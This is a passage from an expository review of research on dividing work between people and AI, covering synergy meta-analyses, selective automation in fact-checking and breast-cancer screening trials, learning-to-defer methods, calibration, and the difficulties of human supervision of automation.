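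There are stronger reasons not to read the new result as cause and effect. None of the comparison comes from randomly assigning people to a divided or a shared version of the same task. Researchers probably divide tasks that are easy to divide, and they may already know whether the person or the AI is better at each part. If so, the advantage might come from the tasks rather than from dividing them. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested each feature of the experiments separately, so they can't distinguish the effects of features that tend to occur together. Nor did they correct for the number of tests, even though about one in twenty irrelevant features should fall below *p* = 0.05 by chance. This makes the synergy result (*p* = 0.031) easy to doubt, though the augmentation result is harder to dismiss. Such patterns can also be unstable. Explanations made no significant difference in 2024 but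 were associated with more augmentation in 2026.

The automated extraction adds some uncertainty, though the checks so far are encouraging. An auditing agent built on a different company's model re-examined 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues still want outsiders to do larger audits, including of how the agents coded features such as whether work was divided. They call their analyses of these features exploratory and ask for controlled experiments.

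### Two kinds of complementarity

*Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans* (Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, 2025) offers a theory of when people and AI should divide the cases in a judgement task and when they should work on them together, which makes the statistical pattern easier to interpret. In the paper, "automation" means that the AI decides a case alone, and "augmentation" means that a person decides it with the AI's help, whether or not that help improves the result. Which is better depends on how the person and the AI complement each other.

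*Between-task complementarity* means that people and AI are good at different cases. In one version of the model, a person's accuracy is 0.4 plus 0.2 times the AI's. On a case where the AI has a 90% chance of being right, the person has a 58% chance, and where the AI has 30%, the person has 46%. It is clearly better to give the AI the first case and the person the second. In another version, the person's accuracy is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the AI's, which gives 82% and 34% on the same two cases. People and AI now do worse on the same cases, so dividing the cases between them gains little. More between-task complementarity therefore favours automating the cases that suit the AI.

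*Within-task complementarity* concerns a single case that both judge. It is high if the person accepts the AI's advice when it is right and ignores it when it is wrong, and it favours joint work. Suppose that people who would have been wrong alone accept right advice a fraction *r* of the time, and people who would have been right accept wrong advice a fraction *w* of the time. Then

*T = H + A(1 − H)r − (1 − A)Hw*

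The second term is the errors the advice repairs, and the third is the errors it causes. If people accept right and wrong advice equally often, *r* equals *w* and the formula reduces to *T = H + r(A − H)*. *T* then always falls between the two solo scores, so synergy requires some ability to tell good advice from bad.

To find out how much of this ability a pair needs, let *R* be the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's odds. Rearranging the formula gives synergy exactly when

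*w/r < R < (1 − w)/(1 − r)*

Below this range the advice does more harm than good, and above it the AI would do better alone.

For the hotel reviews, *R* is about 2.2. People would have had to reject wrong advice at more than 2.2 times the rate at which they rejected right advice. If their mistakes were independent of the AI's, their 69% is what they would have scored by accepting 78% of all advice, good or bad. For the birds, *R* is about 0.63. To reach 90%, people must have accepted at least 65% of the right advice and no more than 22% of the wrong. This fits the suspicion that the bird-watchers knew when to listen, though it doesn't explain how they knew. (Why people misuse advice is a subject for the next section.)

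Fügener and colleagues tested their theory on data from an experiment in August 2019, in which 458 online workers each sorted 100 images into ten classes, such as breeds of dog. Some worked alone and some saw the AI's recommendation. The AI was right on 77 of the images. The researchers then fitted lines relating people's accuracy to how likely the AI was to be right on each image. The lines give these approximate values:

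| AI alone | One person alone | One person with AI | Five people without AI, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 53% | 46% | 71% |
| 70% | 66% | 76% | 81% |
| 95% | 73% | 94% | 87% |

AI advice makes people less accurate on images that are very hard for the AI, and people add nothing to the AI's performance on very easy ones. On images in between, a person with advice is more accurate than either the AI or a person alone. The last column matters because people freed from the easy images can help with the hard ones. Asking five people helps a good deal if they work independently, but not at all if they all see the same bad advice, in which case their accuracy on the hardest images stays at 46%.

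Fügener and colleagues then simulated the best use of a fixed amount of human work, enough for one person per image. The AI judged the 64 easiest images alone. One person with AI advice judged each of the next 16, and groups of about four people without AI judged each of the 20 hardest. Compared with one unaided person per image, this mixture raised accuracy by 19.5 percentage points. Giving every image to the AI raised it by 8.9 points, and giving every person AI advice raised it by 11.7.

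Giving people AI advice on every image beat the AI alone, so this was a case of synergy. Still, most of the mixture's advantage came from dividing the images between people and the AI. The researchers attribute 16.9 of the 19.5 points to replacing people with the AI and 3.0 to moving people to other images, while advice had a slightly negative effect. When they repeated the simulation on images that were hard for both people and the AI, advice contributed 7.2 of the 9.1 points. On images where the AI was far ahead of people, full automation gained 25.9 points and the mixture 25.6, so the mixture was not worth the added complexity.

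This simulation is better evidence for dividing cases than the pattern in the meta-analysis, because it holds the people and the AI constant. But nobody worked under the mixed arrangement. The simulation uses answers from people who had seen all 100 images, so its result depends on the assumption that they would do equally well if they saw only the hardest ones. The Fitts list rests on the same premise, that handing over some of the work leaves the rest unchanged.

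*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how much of the AI's information the person already has, and finds a similar range of AI strength in which the two together beat the better one. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI does harm because people's misuse of it outweighs the little it adds, and a very strong AI does better alone. The range between those points narrows as the overlap grows. A clinic whose AI had learned to imitate its own doctors' readings might therefore have little room for synergy, however accurate the AI became.

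### What medicine has tested

The choice of baseline has had the most attention in diagnosis. In a 2024 randomised trial, *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning*, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4. The doctors with access scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, a difference well within chance. Yet GPT-4 by itself scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

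Larger reviews have not settled how typical that was. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten that qualified. Only two had results on diagnostic accuracy that could be combined. Doctors with AI were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the confidence interval, from 0.08 to 32.74, is too wide to show whether AI helped or hurt. Two studies that scored diagnosis and treatment together gave a clearer average gain of 4.9 percentage points, though the result in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from 32 points worse to 41 points better. AI saved no time overall. It improved the quality of clinical notes, but between 26% and 36% of them contained factual errors. In studies that also tested the AI alone, doctors with AI did not always beat it.

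*Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies that included other kinds of medical AI, similarly found that AI can help clinicians, but that a clinician and AI together rarely outperform the better of the two alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made an initial judgement before seeing the output.

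The most striking recent result comes from a study that did not pair people with AI. In October 2026, *Science* published this study of Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which the company announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The test turns 304 difficult published cases into step-by-step encounters. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the same test, explains that a doctor or an AI decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis, while a separate language model holds the case file and reveals only what the diagnostician requests.

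The system was right in 83% of these cases, according to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor") (Park, 2026). Doctors scored 22% from memory and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%. Park also reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the doctors were generalists and internists, whereas hospitals would send cases this hard to specialists or a team. The study was also a simulation and did not establish what happens to patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. Microsoft has arranged a study at a Boston hospital.

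These figures give *H* and *A* but not *T*, so they can't show either augmentation or synergy. They do show how hard synergy would be to achieve. With doctors at 36% and the system at 83%, *R* is about 8.7. If doctors rejected 10% of the system's correct diagnoses, they would have to reject at least 87% of its wrong ones for the pair to beat the system alone. On the emergency cases, where the gap is smaller, they would have to reject at least 45%. These thresholds assume that doctors are equally accurate on the cases the system gets right and those it gets wrong. If doctors are more accurate on the cases it gets wrong, the thresholds are lower. The gap would also be smaller for a specialist. Testing for synergy would require a hospital study that includes doctors working with the system.

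### Being good with AI

Averages over pairs also hide differences between people. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (November 2026), Riedl and Weidmann analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants first worked alone and then in conversation with one of two language models from 2024. Working alone, people averaged 55.5%, GPT-4o scored 71% and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 39%.

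In Riedl and Weidmann's study, people and AI together beat the better of the two. People with GPT-4o outscored GPT-4o alone, and people with Llama outscored people alone, who did better than Llama alone. Compared with people working alone, accuracy rose by 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 16 with Llama. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but gains over the person alone are augmentation. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they can't simply have been copying its answers.

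That is a much better result than the average in either meta-analysis, and conversation may be the reason. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same methods to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed advice with an explanation and could not reply. Those pairs also beat both baselines on average, but only because people deferred to the AI when it was right. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. The contrast is some evidence that conversation helps, but the two experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, any of which could explain some of the difference.

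The study's main purpose was to separate people's ability to work alone from their ability to work with AI. Its statistical model estimates both abilities for each person, allowing for the difficulty of each question. The correlation between the two was 0.34, but most people answered only three questions alone, which is too few to judge anyone's ability well. Among those who answered six alone, the correlation was 0.64 and could have been as high as 0.79. Even at that upper limit, 38% of the variation in ability with AI would not be explained by the ability to work alone.

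People who did well alone still tended to do best with AI, but their ranking changed. The weakest gained most, and the spread in performance shrank by 59%, partly because the strongest had less room to improve. A clinic that chooses the doctors who do best alone to work with the AI may therefore miss some who would do best with it. To find them, it would have to test doctors both with and without the AI.

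Riedl and Weidmann think that part of the second ability is a sense of what the other party knows. Psychologists call this *theory of mind*, and it also predicts who does well in human teams. Riedl and Weidmann had language models rate how far each person's prompts took account of what the AI knew and could do. People with higher ratings did better with AI but not reliably better alone. When the same person's rating rose from one question to the next, the AI's replies improved too, which a fixed trait such as experience with chatbots can't explain. But the ratings come from the prompts themselves, and a clear, complete prompt might get a better reply even if its writer hadn't thought about what the AI knew. The link grew stronger when Riedl and Weidmann controlled for the prompts' length, readability and spelling. They did not try to train anyone in the skill, so it remains unclear whether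 people can learn it.

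## Automating some cases and leaving the rest to people

If a clinic's AI reads most scans better than its doctors do but some worse, the clinic can use selective automation to give each scan to whichever is likely to read it better, without having both read it. Dividing images this way produced most of the gain in Fügener and colleagues' simulation. To divide the work well, a clinic needs to know how often the AI and its doctors are right on each kind of case.

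### A rule for drawing the line

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) derives a rule for tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a statement is true or false. The AI gives each statement a probability *x* of being true. This probability is *calibrated* if it matches how often statements with that rating are true, so that 80% of the statements rated 0.8 are true. When *x* is calibrated, the AI's answer is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). At *x* = 0.8 it answers "true" and is right 80% of the time, and at *x* = 0.1 it answers "false" and is right 90% of the time.

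The other quantity is *V(x)*, the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see *x* before answering. It reflects what people know, how hard they look for evidence and how much they trust the AI. A designer can measure *V(x)* without a theory of any of these by recording how often people are right at each value of *x*.

Overall accuracy is an average over all the cases, so the designer gets the highest average by choosing the better option at each value of *x*:

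*automate if max(x, 1 − x) > V(x); otherwise let a person decide*

A person who weighed all the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI, because they could copy its answer and would change it only with good reason. *V(x)* would then never be below max(*x*, 1 − *x*), so automating a case might save time but could not improve accuracy. The rule therefore automates cases only where people use the AI's information badly.

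For 60% of the cases in an invented example, the AI's confidence is 95%, and people who see its assessment get 88% right. For the other 40%, its confidence is 65%, and they get 74% right.

| Who decides | Confident cases | Uncertain cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 95% | 65% | 83.0% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's help | 88% | 74% | 82.4% |
| AI decides the confident cases, people the rest | 95% | 74% | 86.6% |

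The last figure is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 74. Who decides matters a good deal on each kind of case, but the differences run in opposite directions and nearly cancel out, so the first two rows are almost equal. An organisation that compared only those rows might wrongly conclude that it hardly matters who decides.

### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the rule in 2024. They asked GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, whether each of 41,969 statements based on Wikipedia was true; 65.4% were. To calibrate the answers, they sorted the model's raw scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of true statements in its bin. The model had no internet access, but the participants could search the web. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of winning another $20.

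In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with *x* on the screen. They were right 73.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, but people and the AI did better on different statements. When the AI put the chance at 50%, no better than a coin toss, people got 62% right. People were less accurate than the AI when it was confident. For example, they got about 79% right at an *x* of 0.81. The AI was more accurate whenever *x* was below 0.33 or above 0.69, so the rule automates those statements and leaves the rest to people.

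The researchers could also use the first stage to predict how well people would do under untried arrangements. They assumed that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they receive, whichever arrangement produced it. If so, people who learn only that 57% of a batch of statements are true should do as well as people who see an *x* of 0.57 on a single statement.

In the second stage, 2,000 new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies. The times below are averages over all statements, counting automated ones as zero.

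| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people see *x* on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases; people judge the rest without *x* | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything and see *x* | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
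| People decide everything without *x* | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

When people decided every case, those who saw *x* were more accurate than those who didn't, but slightly less accurate than the AI alone, so there was augmentation without synergy. Selective automation produced synergy, but it beat full automation by only 1.6 percentage points.

Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its assessments of the rest added just 0.2 points, which is well within chance. The same information had added about 3.5 points when people decided every case. The gain shrank because the AI's advice is most useful when it is confident, and selective automation takes those cases away from people. The AI is unsure about the statements that remain, and a fact-checker learns little from seeing 60% instead of 45%. In the invented example, if people got 73% of the uncertain cases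 right without the AI's assessments, instead of 74% with them, selective automation would still score 86.2%.

A more elaborate combination would have gained little. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a statistical rule that used both the participant's stated probability and the AI's to choose the likelier answer. It scored 75.3%, compared with 74.9% for the best policy in the table.

All the predictions were within 1.6 points of the results. People without the AI's help did better than predicted, probably because the statements the AI was sure about were also slightly easier for people. This slightly violates the assumption behind the predictions, but it did not change which policies performed best.

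The finding that advice adds almost nothing may not apply to other ways of giving advice. These participants saw a single number and could not ask the AI for its reasons. Riedl and Weidmann found much larger gains when people could talk to the AI.

### Why people did worse than the AI

On the confident statements, people would have scored higher by copying the AI, so they gave its assessment too little weight compared with their own evidence. They might have underrated the AI or overrated themselves. Underweighting the AI is the opposite of automation bias, in which people follow a machine without checking it enough.

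The two explanations can be separated with a simple model of how people combine evidence. Let *s* be the probability that a person's own evidence suggests, and *p* the probability they finally settle on. Then

*logit(p) = b · logit(x) + c · logit(s)*

where logit(*x*) is the logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*). On this scale, independent pieces of evidence simply add up. If true and false statements are equally common and the two sources are independent, the ideal weights are *b* = 1 and *c* = 1. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the fact-checkers used 0.8 for the AI and 1.6 for themselves. In an earlier experiment, professional radiologists had used 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for themselves.

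Suppose the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, but a person's own search suggests 30%. With ideal weights, the person would end at 63% and answer "true". They would end at 44% with the fact-checkers' weights, which put too much on the person's own evidence, and at 41% with the radiologists' weights, which put too little on the AI's. In both cases they would answer "false". In this model, the answer depends only on the ratio of the weight on the person's own evidence to the weight on the AI's, which is 2 to 1 for the fact-checkers and more than 3 to 1 for the radiologists.

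The cause still matters to anyone trying to correct the error. Using a more flexible version of the model, the researchers estimated that removing the fact-checkers' overconfidence would raise their accuracy by 1.7 points, while removing their neglect of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. Participants' answers also suggest overconfidence, since 29% of the statements they rated certainly false were true. Convincing them that the AI is reliable would therefore do little. Showing them their own record might do more, although the experiment did not try to train anyone. The researchers suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. This is a guess based on two experiments that differed in many other ways.

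People also put in less effort when the AI's confidence was high, spending about 40% less time on statements with an *x* of 1 than on those with an *x* of 0.5. This did little harm overall. Showing *x* made people's own evidence 2.7 percentage points less likely to point to the right answer on statements the AI rated below 25%, but hardly changed it on the rest.

Effort can matter more in settings other than the fact-checking experiment. Agarwal and colleagues cite a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters put in nearly 40% less effort when the AI's advice was more precise, and did better with a less precise AI. In such cases, making the advice less precise might help. In the fact-checking experiment, reducing the advice to three levels neither helped nor hurt.

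A designer might instead try to overcome people's resistance by exaggerating the AI's assessments, for example by reporting 100% whenever the real figure is 75% or more. The researchers estimate that this would raise accuracy to 74.7% if people took the numbers at face value, nearly matching selective automation. Once people learned to discount the numbers, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for unexaggerated ones.

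### What a stronger AI changes

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. They gave Sol web access and asked it to assign a probability to each of 5,000 randomly chosen statements. They calibrated its answers and applied the *V(x)* they had measured in 2024.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
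| People decide everything and see *x* | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best selective automation | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, the best arrangement still gives people about one statement in seven, but this raises accuracy by only 0.4 points over full automation. Most of those statements are close to the cutoff for automation, where it makes little difference who decides. Letting people make every decision with Sol's help would lower accuracy by more than three points compared with letting Sol decide alone. With GPT-4o, the same arrangement raised accuracy slightly.

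No participant worked with Sol, so the estimate assumes that people would respond to a 60% from Sol exactly as they did to a 60% from GPT-4o, and would be right as often. That is doubtful. In 2024 people could search the web and GPT-4o could not, which must explain some of their lead on the statements where GPT-4o had low confidence. If Sol still has low confidence in its answer after a web search, a person with the same search engine will probably struggle with the statement too. If so, people add even less than 0.4 points. Sol also tended to give round numbers, which makes its assessments less precise than they could be and may have lowered the estimate.

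The accuracy figures for Sol are also too low. The researchers checked 20 of the answers counted as Sol's mistakes and found that the official label was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If that small sample is typical, Sol was really wrong on only about 5% of statements, which leaves people even less to correct.

### Radiologists reading with AI

The radiologists' weights come from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023). The experiment varied whether professional radiologists assessing a patient saw an AI's predictions, and whether they saw contextual information about the patient that the AI did not have. The contextual information improved their performance, but the AI's predictions did not, on average.

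The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading. The two are not independent, because the doctor and the AI may both be reacting to the same shadow on the image. A doctor who treats their agreement as two separate pieces of evidence counts that shadow twice. The paper concludes that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital should give most cases either to a doctor alone or to the AI alone, and seldom to a doctor with the AI's help. An August 2026 revision keeps the findings about both kinds of information and both mistakes.

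The later fact-checking experiment led to much the same design in a different way. The agreement is encouraging because professionals reading scans and amateurs checking Wikipedia facts have little in common. In both settings the AI's advice was useful, but people didn't benefit from it as much as they could have.

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the paper's four authors, has since argued for this kind of division in practice. In an editorial with the cardiologist Eric Topol, announced by the Radiological Society of North America in July 2025 (RSNA, 2025), he called for a clear separation of roles between AI and radiologists. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'* describes one of their models, in which AI handles some images, radiologists handle others, and the two work together on the rest.

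### Trials in breast screening

Researchers have tested dividing cases between AI and radiologists on real patients in breast screening. In some European programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram, although the great majority are normal. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

In MASAI's AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings, but it cleared nobody by itself, so MASAI tested assisted judgement rather than selective automation in the strict sense.

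The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. This is a stricter test than counting the cancers found, because a programme can find more cancers by detecting tumours that would never have caused harm. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). MASAI was designed to show that the AI arrangement was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did. AI may also reduce interval cancers, but the trial did not show that it does.

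In the MASAI trial, screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The gain held across ages and breast densities, and for invasive cancers, but not for cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. Radiologists also did 44% less reading, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The trial didn't test using AI only to sort examinations or only to help with detection, so it can't show which of these helped. It also didn't test the AI alone, so it shows an improvement over two radiologists, but not whether radiologists working with AI outperform the AI by itself.

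A Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot went further and let the AI clear women without any human reading. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI labelled 19,917 of 31,301 examinations as normal. Two radiologists with AI support read each of the other 11,384. This cut the number of readings by 63.6%.

In results published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 and summarised by France's Institut national du cancer, the AI arrangement found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.3 for standard double reading. But it recalled 14.8% more women, too large an increase to meet the trial's standard. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the share of recalled women who had cancer did not fall.

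Radiologists found the extra cancers in the third of examinations they still read, with the AI's help. The automated part could not have contributed, because the AI called back none of the women it cleared. The clearest evidence on automation itself therefore comes from the women who had tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional kind of mammogram. For them, the arrangement cut reading by 65.5%, while cancer detection and recalls stayed about the same.

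In November 2026 England began a trial of AI-assisted screening that should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Algorithms that learn when to defer

A system that sends a person every case below a fixed level of AI confidence doesn't account for how accurate that person is. The AI should keep a case it is 65% sure about if the available person would be right only 55% of the time, and it should hand over a case it is 90% sure about if the person would be right 97% of the time.

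*Learning to defer* is a way of training an AI to take this into account. From past cases that include both the right answer and a person's answer, the system learns to classify cases and to predict where the person is likely to do better, and it passes those cases on. If it learns both at once, it can concentrate on the cases it will keep. *MIT Researchers Develop AI System That Defers to a Human Collaborator* (Curry, 2020) describes an early system that also adjusted to the expert's skill and available time. The expert and the AI together performed 8% better than either alone.

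Agarwal and colleagues criticise this line of work for treating people's accuracy on a case as fixed, because people change their answers when they know why they have received a case. Participants who saw no AI assessment were right on about 61% of the statements that the AI rated as probably false. A standard deferral algorithm would use that figure to predict people's accuracy on these statements under the policy with three levels. But participants who learned that such a statement had a 24% chance of being true were right 73% of the time, so the algorithm would send people too few of these cases. The same problem arises if people get tired or improve with practice, so the system needs new records of their answers from time to time.

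### When the AI's confidence is wrong

All these arrangements depend on the AI's confidence matching its accuracy. In the invented example, automating the confident cases improves accuracy only if the AI gets more than 88% of them right. If its stated confidence is 95% but it gets only 85% of them right, selective automation is 80.6% accurate overall. People who decided every case with the AI's help would still be 82.4% accurate overall if they kept getting 88% of the confident cases right, though the AI's extra mistakes would probably mislead some of them.

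Agarwal and colleagues consider calibration a fairly weak requirement. Anyone with a record of the AI's scores and the right answers can recalibrate it, and can do so again if conditions change slowly. But a software update can change them overnight. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a mammography AI. The old version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the new one to 93.5%. The new version is better, but a clinic that switches to it and keeps the same cut-off will divide its cases differently.

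Selective automation also makes errors harder to notice, because nobody looks at the cases the AI decides. A clinic can deal with this by sending a random sample of those cases to people. If the right answers are quickly available, a sample of 200 is enough to distinguish 95% accuracy from 88%. Cancer screening needs a far larger sample, since nearly all the cleared scans would be normal even if the AI had chosen them at random. A missed cancer may also take two years to be discovered.

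### Unusual cases

A well-calibrated AI can still make serious errors on rare kinds of cases. An AI that is right on 95% of the cases where it is confident could be right on only 60% of a small group of them, such as scans of women with a particular implant. A doctor might notice the implant and be more careful, but under selective automation no doctor sees the scan. A clinic can measure the AI and its doctors separately on such a group, or send the whole group to doctors, but only if someone has thought of the group in advance.

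Still, an unusual case should go to a person only if the person would do better on it. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* looked back at 1,254 breast cancers and found that the AI had given 26 of them its lowest score, which it gave to about a fifth of all examinations. Radiologists had found only 3 of these 26 at screening. The other 23 were interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed too. If the AI had cleared every scan with that score, it would have missed 3 of the 949 cancers that radiologists found.

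More cancers are missed as the AI clears more scans. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a later Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations, in which sending only the high-risk scans to radiologists would have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Both studies applied a rule to old records, so they could not measure whether radiologists would find more cancers if they had fewer scans to read. The Spanish trial suggests that AI support for the remaining scans can more than make up for the missed cancers.

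Plain accuracy is the wrong measure for decisions like these, because it counts a missed cancer as no worse than a needless recall. The designer can adapt the rule by replacing accuracy with a score that weights each error by how serious it is. A clinic that does so may well automate only one of the two decisions, as in the Spanish trial, where the AI could declare a woman's scan normal but could not recall her.

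### The wish for a human decision-maker

Some organisations want a person to make every decision, perhaps because the law requires it or because the people affected want someone who can answer for the result. Agarwal and colleagues treat this requirement as a constraint on the design, so its effects can be estimated. In their experiment, it lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and more than doubled the human time. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated loss in accuracy is 3.7 points. An organisation that still wants a person to make every decision should at least show people the AI's assessment of every case, since that is when advice helps most.

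Keeping a person on every case can still save time. In the MASAI trial, a radiologist read every mammogram, and screening still caught a larger share of cancers with much less reading. This was possible because the standard was two radiologists per scan, so one could be removed and a person would still read it. A clinic that already uses one radiologist per scan could not save time this way.

People can also keep control without deciding each case. They can set the cut-offs, audit a sample of the automated decisions and review any case a patient asks them to. This may satisfy someone who wants a person involved so that errors are corrected, but not someone who believes a machine should never make this kind of decision about them.

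If a person must decide every case, accuracy will suffer on the cases where the AI is confident unless people learn to overrule it only when it is wrong, or stop overruling it. The fact-checkers could not limit their overruling to the AI's mistakes. A doctor who stopped overruling the AI on these cases would match its accuracy but would no longer have any meaningful involvement in them.

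## Supervising automation and taking over when it fails

An organisation that lets an AI decide cases usually still has someone supervise it. People call this keeping a human "in the loop", whether the human is a doctor who rereads every scan or a clerk who routinely clicks "approve". The supervisor must catch the AI's mistakes while it runs and take over when it can't continue. Researchers have studied both duties since long before generative AI, and much of what they found is discouraging.

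### When a person in the loop can change the outcome

To be meaningfully involved, a person needs information, time, competence and authority, and having more of one doesn't make up for lacking another. The information must include evidence about the case that doesn't come from the AI, because a doctor who sees only "normal, 97%" has no basis for disagreeing.

A reviewer who approves 400 AI outputs an hour has nine seconds for each. The fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment spent about 45 seconds on each statement and still got more than a quarter wrong. In nine seconds, even an expert with full power to reject outputs will catch only obvious errors. That might be enough for photographs of dented packaging, but it isn't enough for loan applications. The lender would learn more if the reviewer read 20 applications properly.

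A pilot supervising an autopilot can see from the instruments what the aircraft is doing and can switch the autopilot off at any moment. The pilot's competence to take over depends on how recently they have flown by hand. A fault may leave minutes to think at cruising height but only seconds just above the runway. The same pilot can therefore be meaningfully involved at one point in a flight and not at another.

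Editors can't tell from an AI's draft alone whether its facts are true, even though they seem the best placed of all supervisors, since they see the whole text and can reject it. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a trial at NYU Langone Health in which an AI tool wrote summaries of hospital stays for 100 admissions. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI's summaries than of those written by physicians, yet senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in the AI's. Fluent prose may have hidden the errors. To catch them, an editor has to check the patient's record, which takes time. Editors will also seldom use their power to reject a draft if they then have to write a new one on a tight deadline.

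How often supervisors overrule the AI isn't enough to tell whether their involvement is meaningful, because a reviewer who never rejects anything might have an AI that makes no mistakes or might not be reading its output.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of why supervision goes wrong is *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about process plants and flight decks by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). It starts from the tasks that designers could not automate. In a highly automated plant, these are essentially monitoring the machine and, rarely, taking over from it.

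People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Designers therefore add automatic alarms, but someone then has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

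Even a person who stays alert may be unable to supervise automation effectively. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, a person can't verify its decisions as they happen. The supervisor can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and it is unclear why human judgement should be good enough for that if it wasn't good enough to make the decisions.

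Taking over requires abilities that monitoring does not exercise. Physical skills fade without use, and people learn how a plant behaves mainly by running it. An operator also needs to understand what the process is currently doing, which takes time. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. A supervisor who has to take over suddenly starts without that understanding, probably when the process is already going wrong and requires more skill than usual.

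Automation leaves people the job of supervising it and taking over when it fails, but makes them worse at that job. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

Some of these premises apply to other work better than others. A screening clinic has no continuous process to lose track of. Each scan is a separate case, so a doctor who takes over at noon can start with the next one. Checking is also sometimes far easier than doing, since someone who couldn't write a program can still see that it crashes. The argument fits AI agents more closely. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies it to office work in which agents act while a person watches and steps in when needed. Suppose an agent has spent six hours changing a company's software when something breaks. Its supervisor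 then has a failing system and no idea what state it is in, much like Bainbridge's operator.

### Better on ordinary days, worse on bad ones

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They tested the hypothesis that more automation helps more while it works and hurts more when it fails. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, calls this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

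Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the four researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by result, treating conditions as tied unless they differed significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order).

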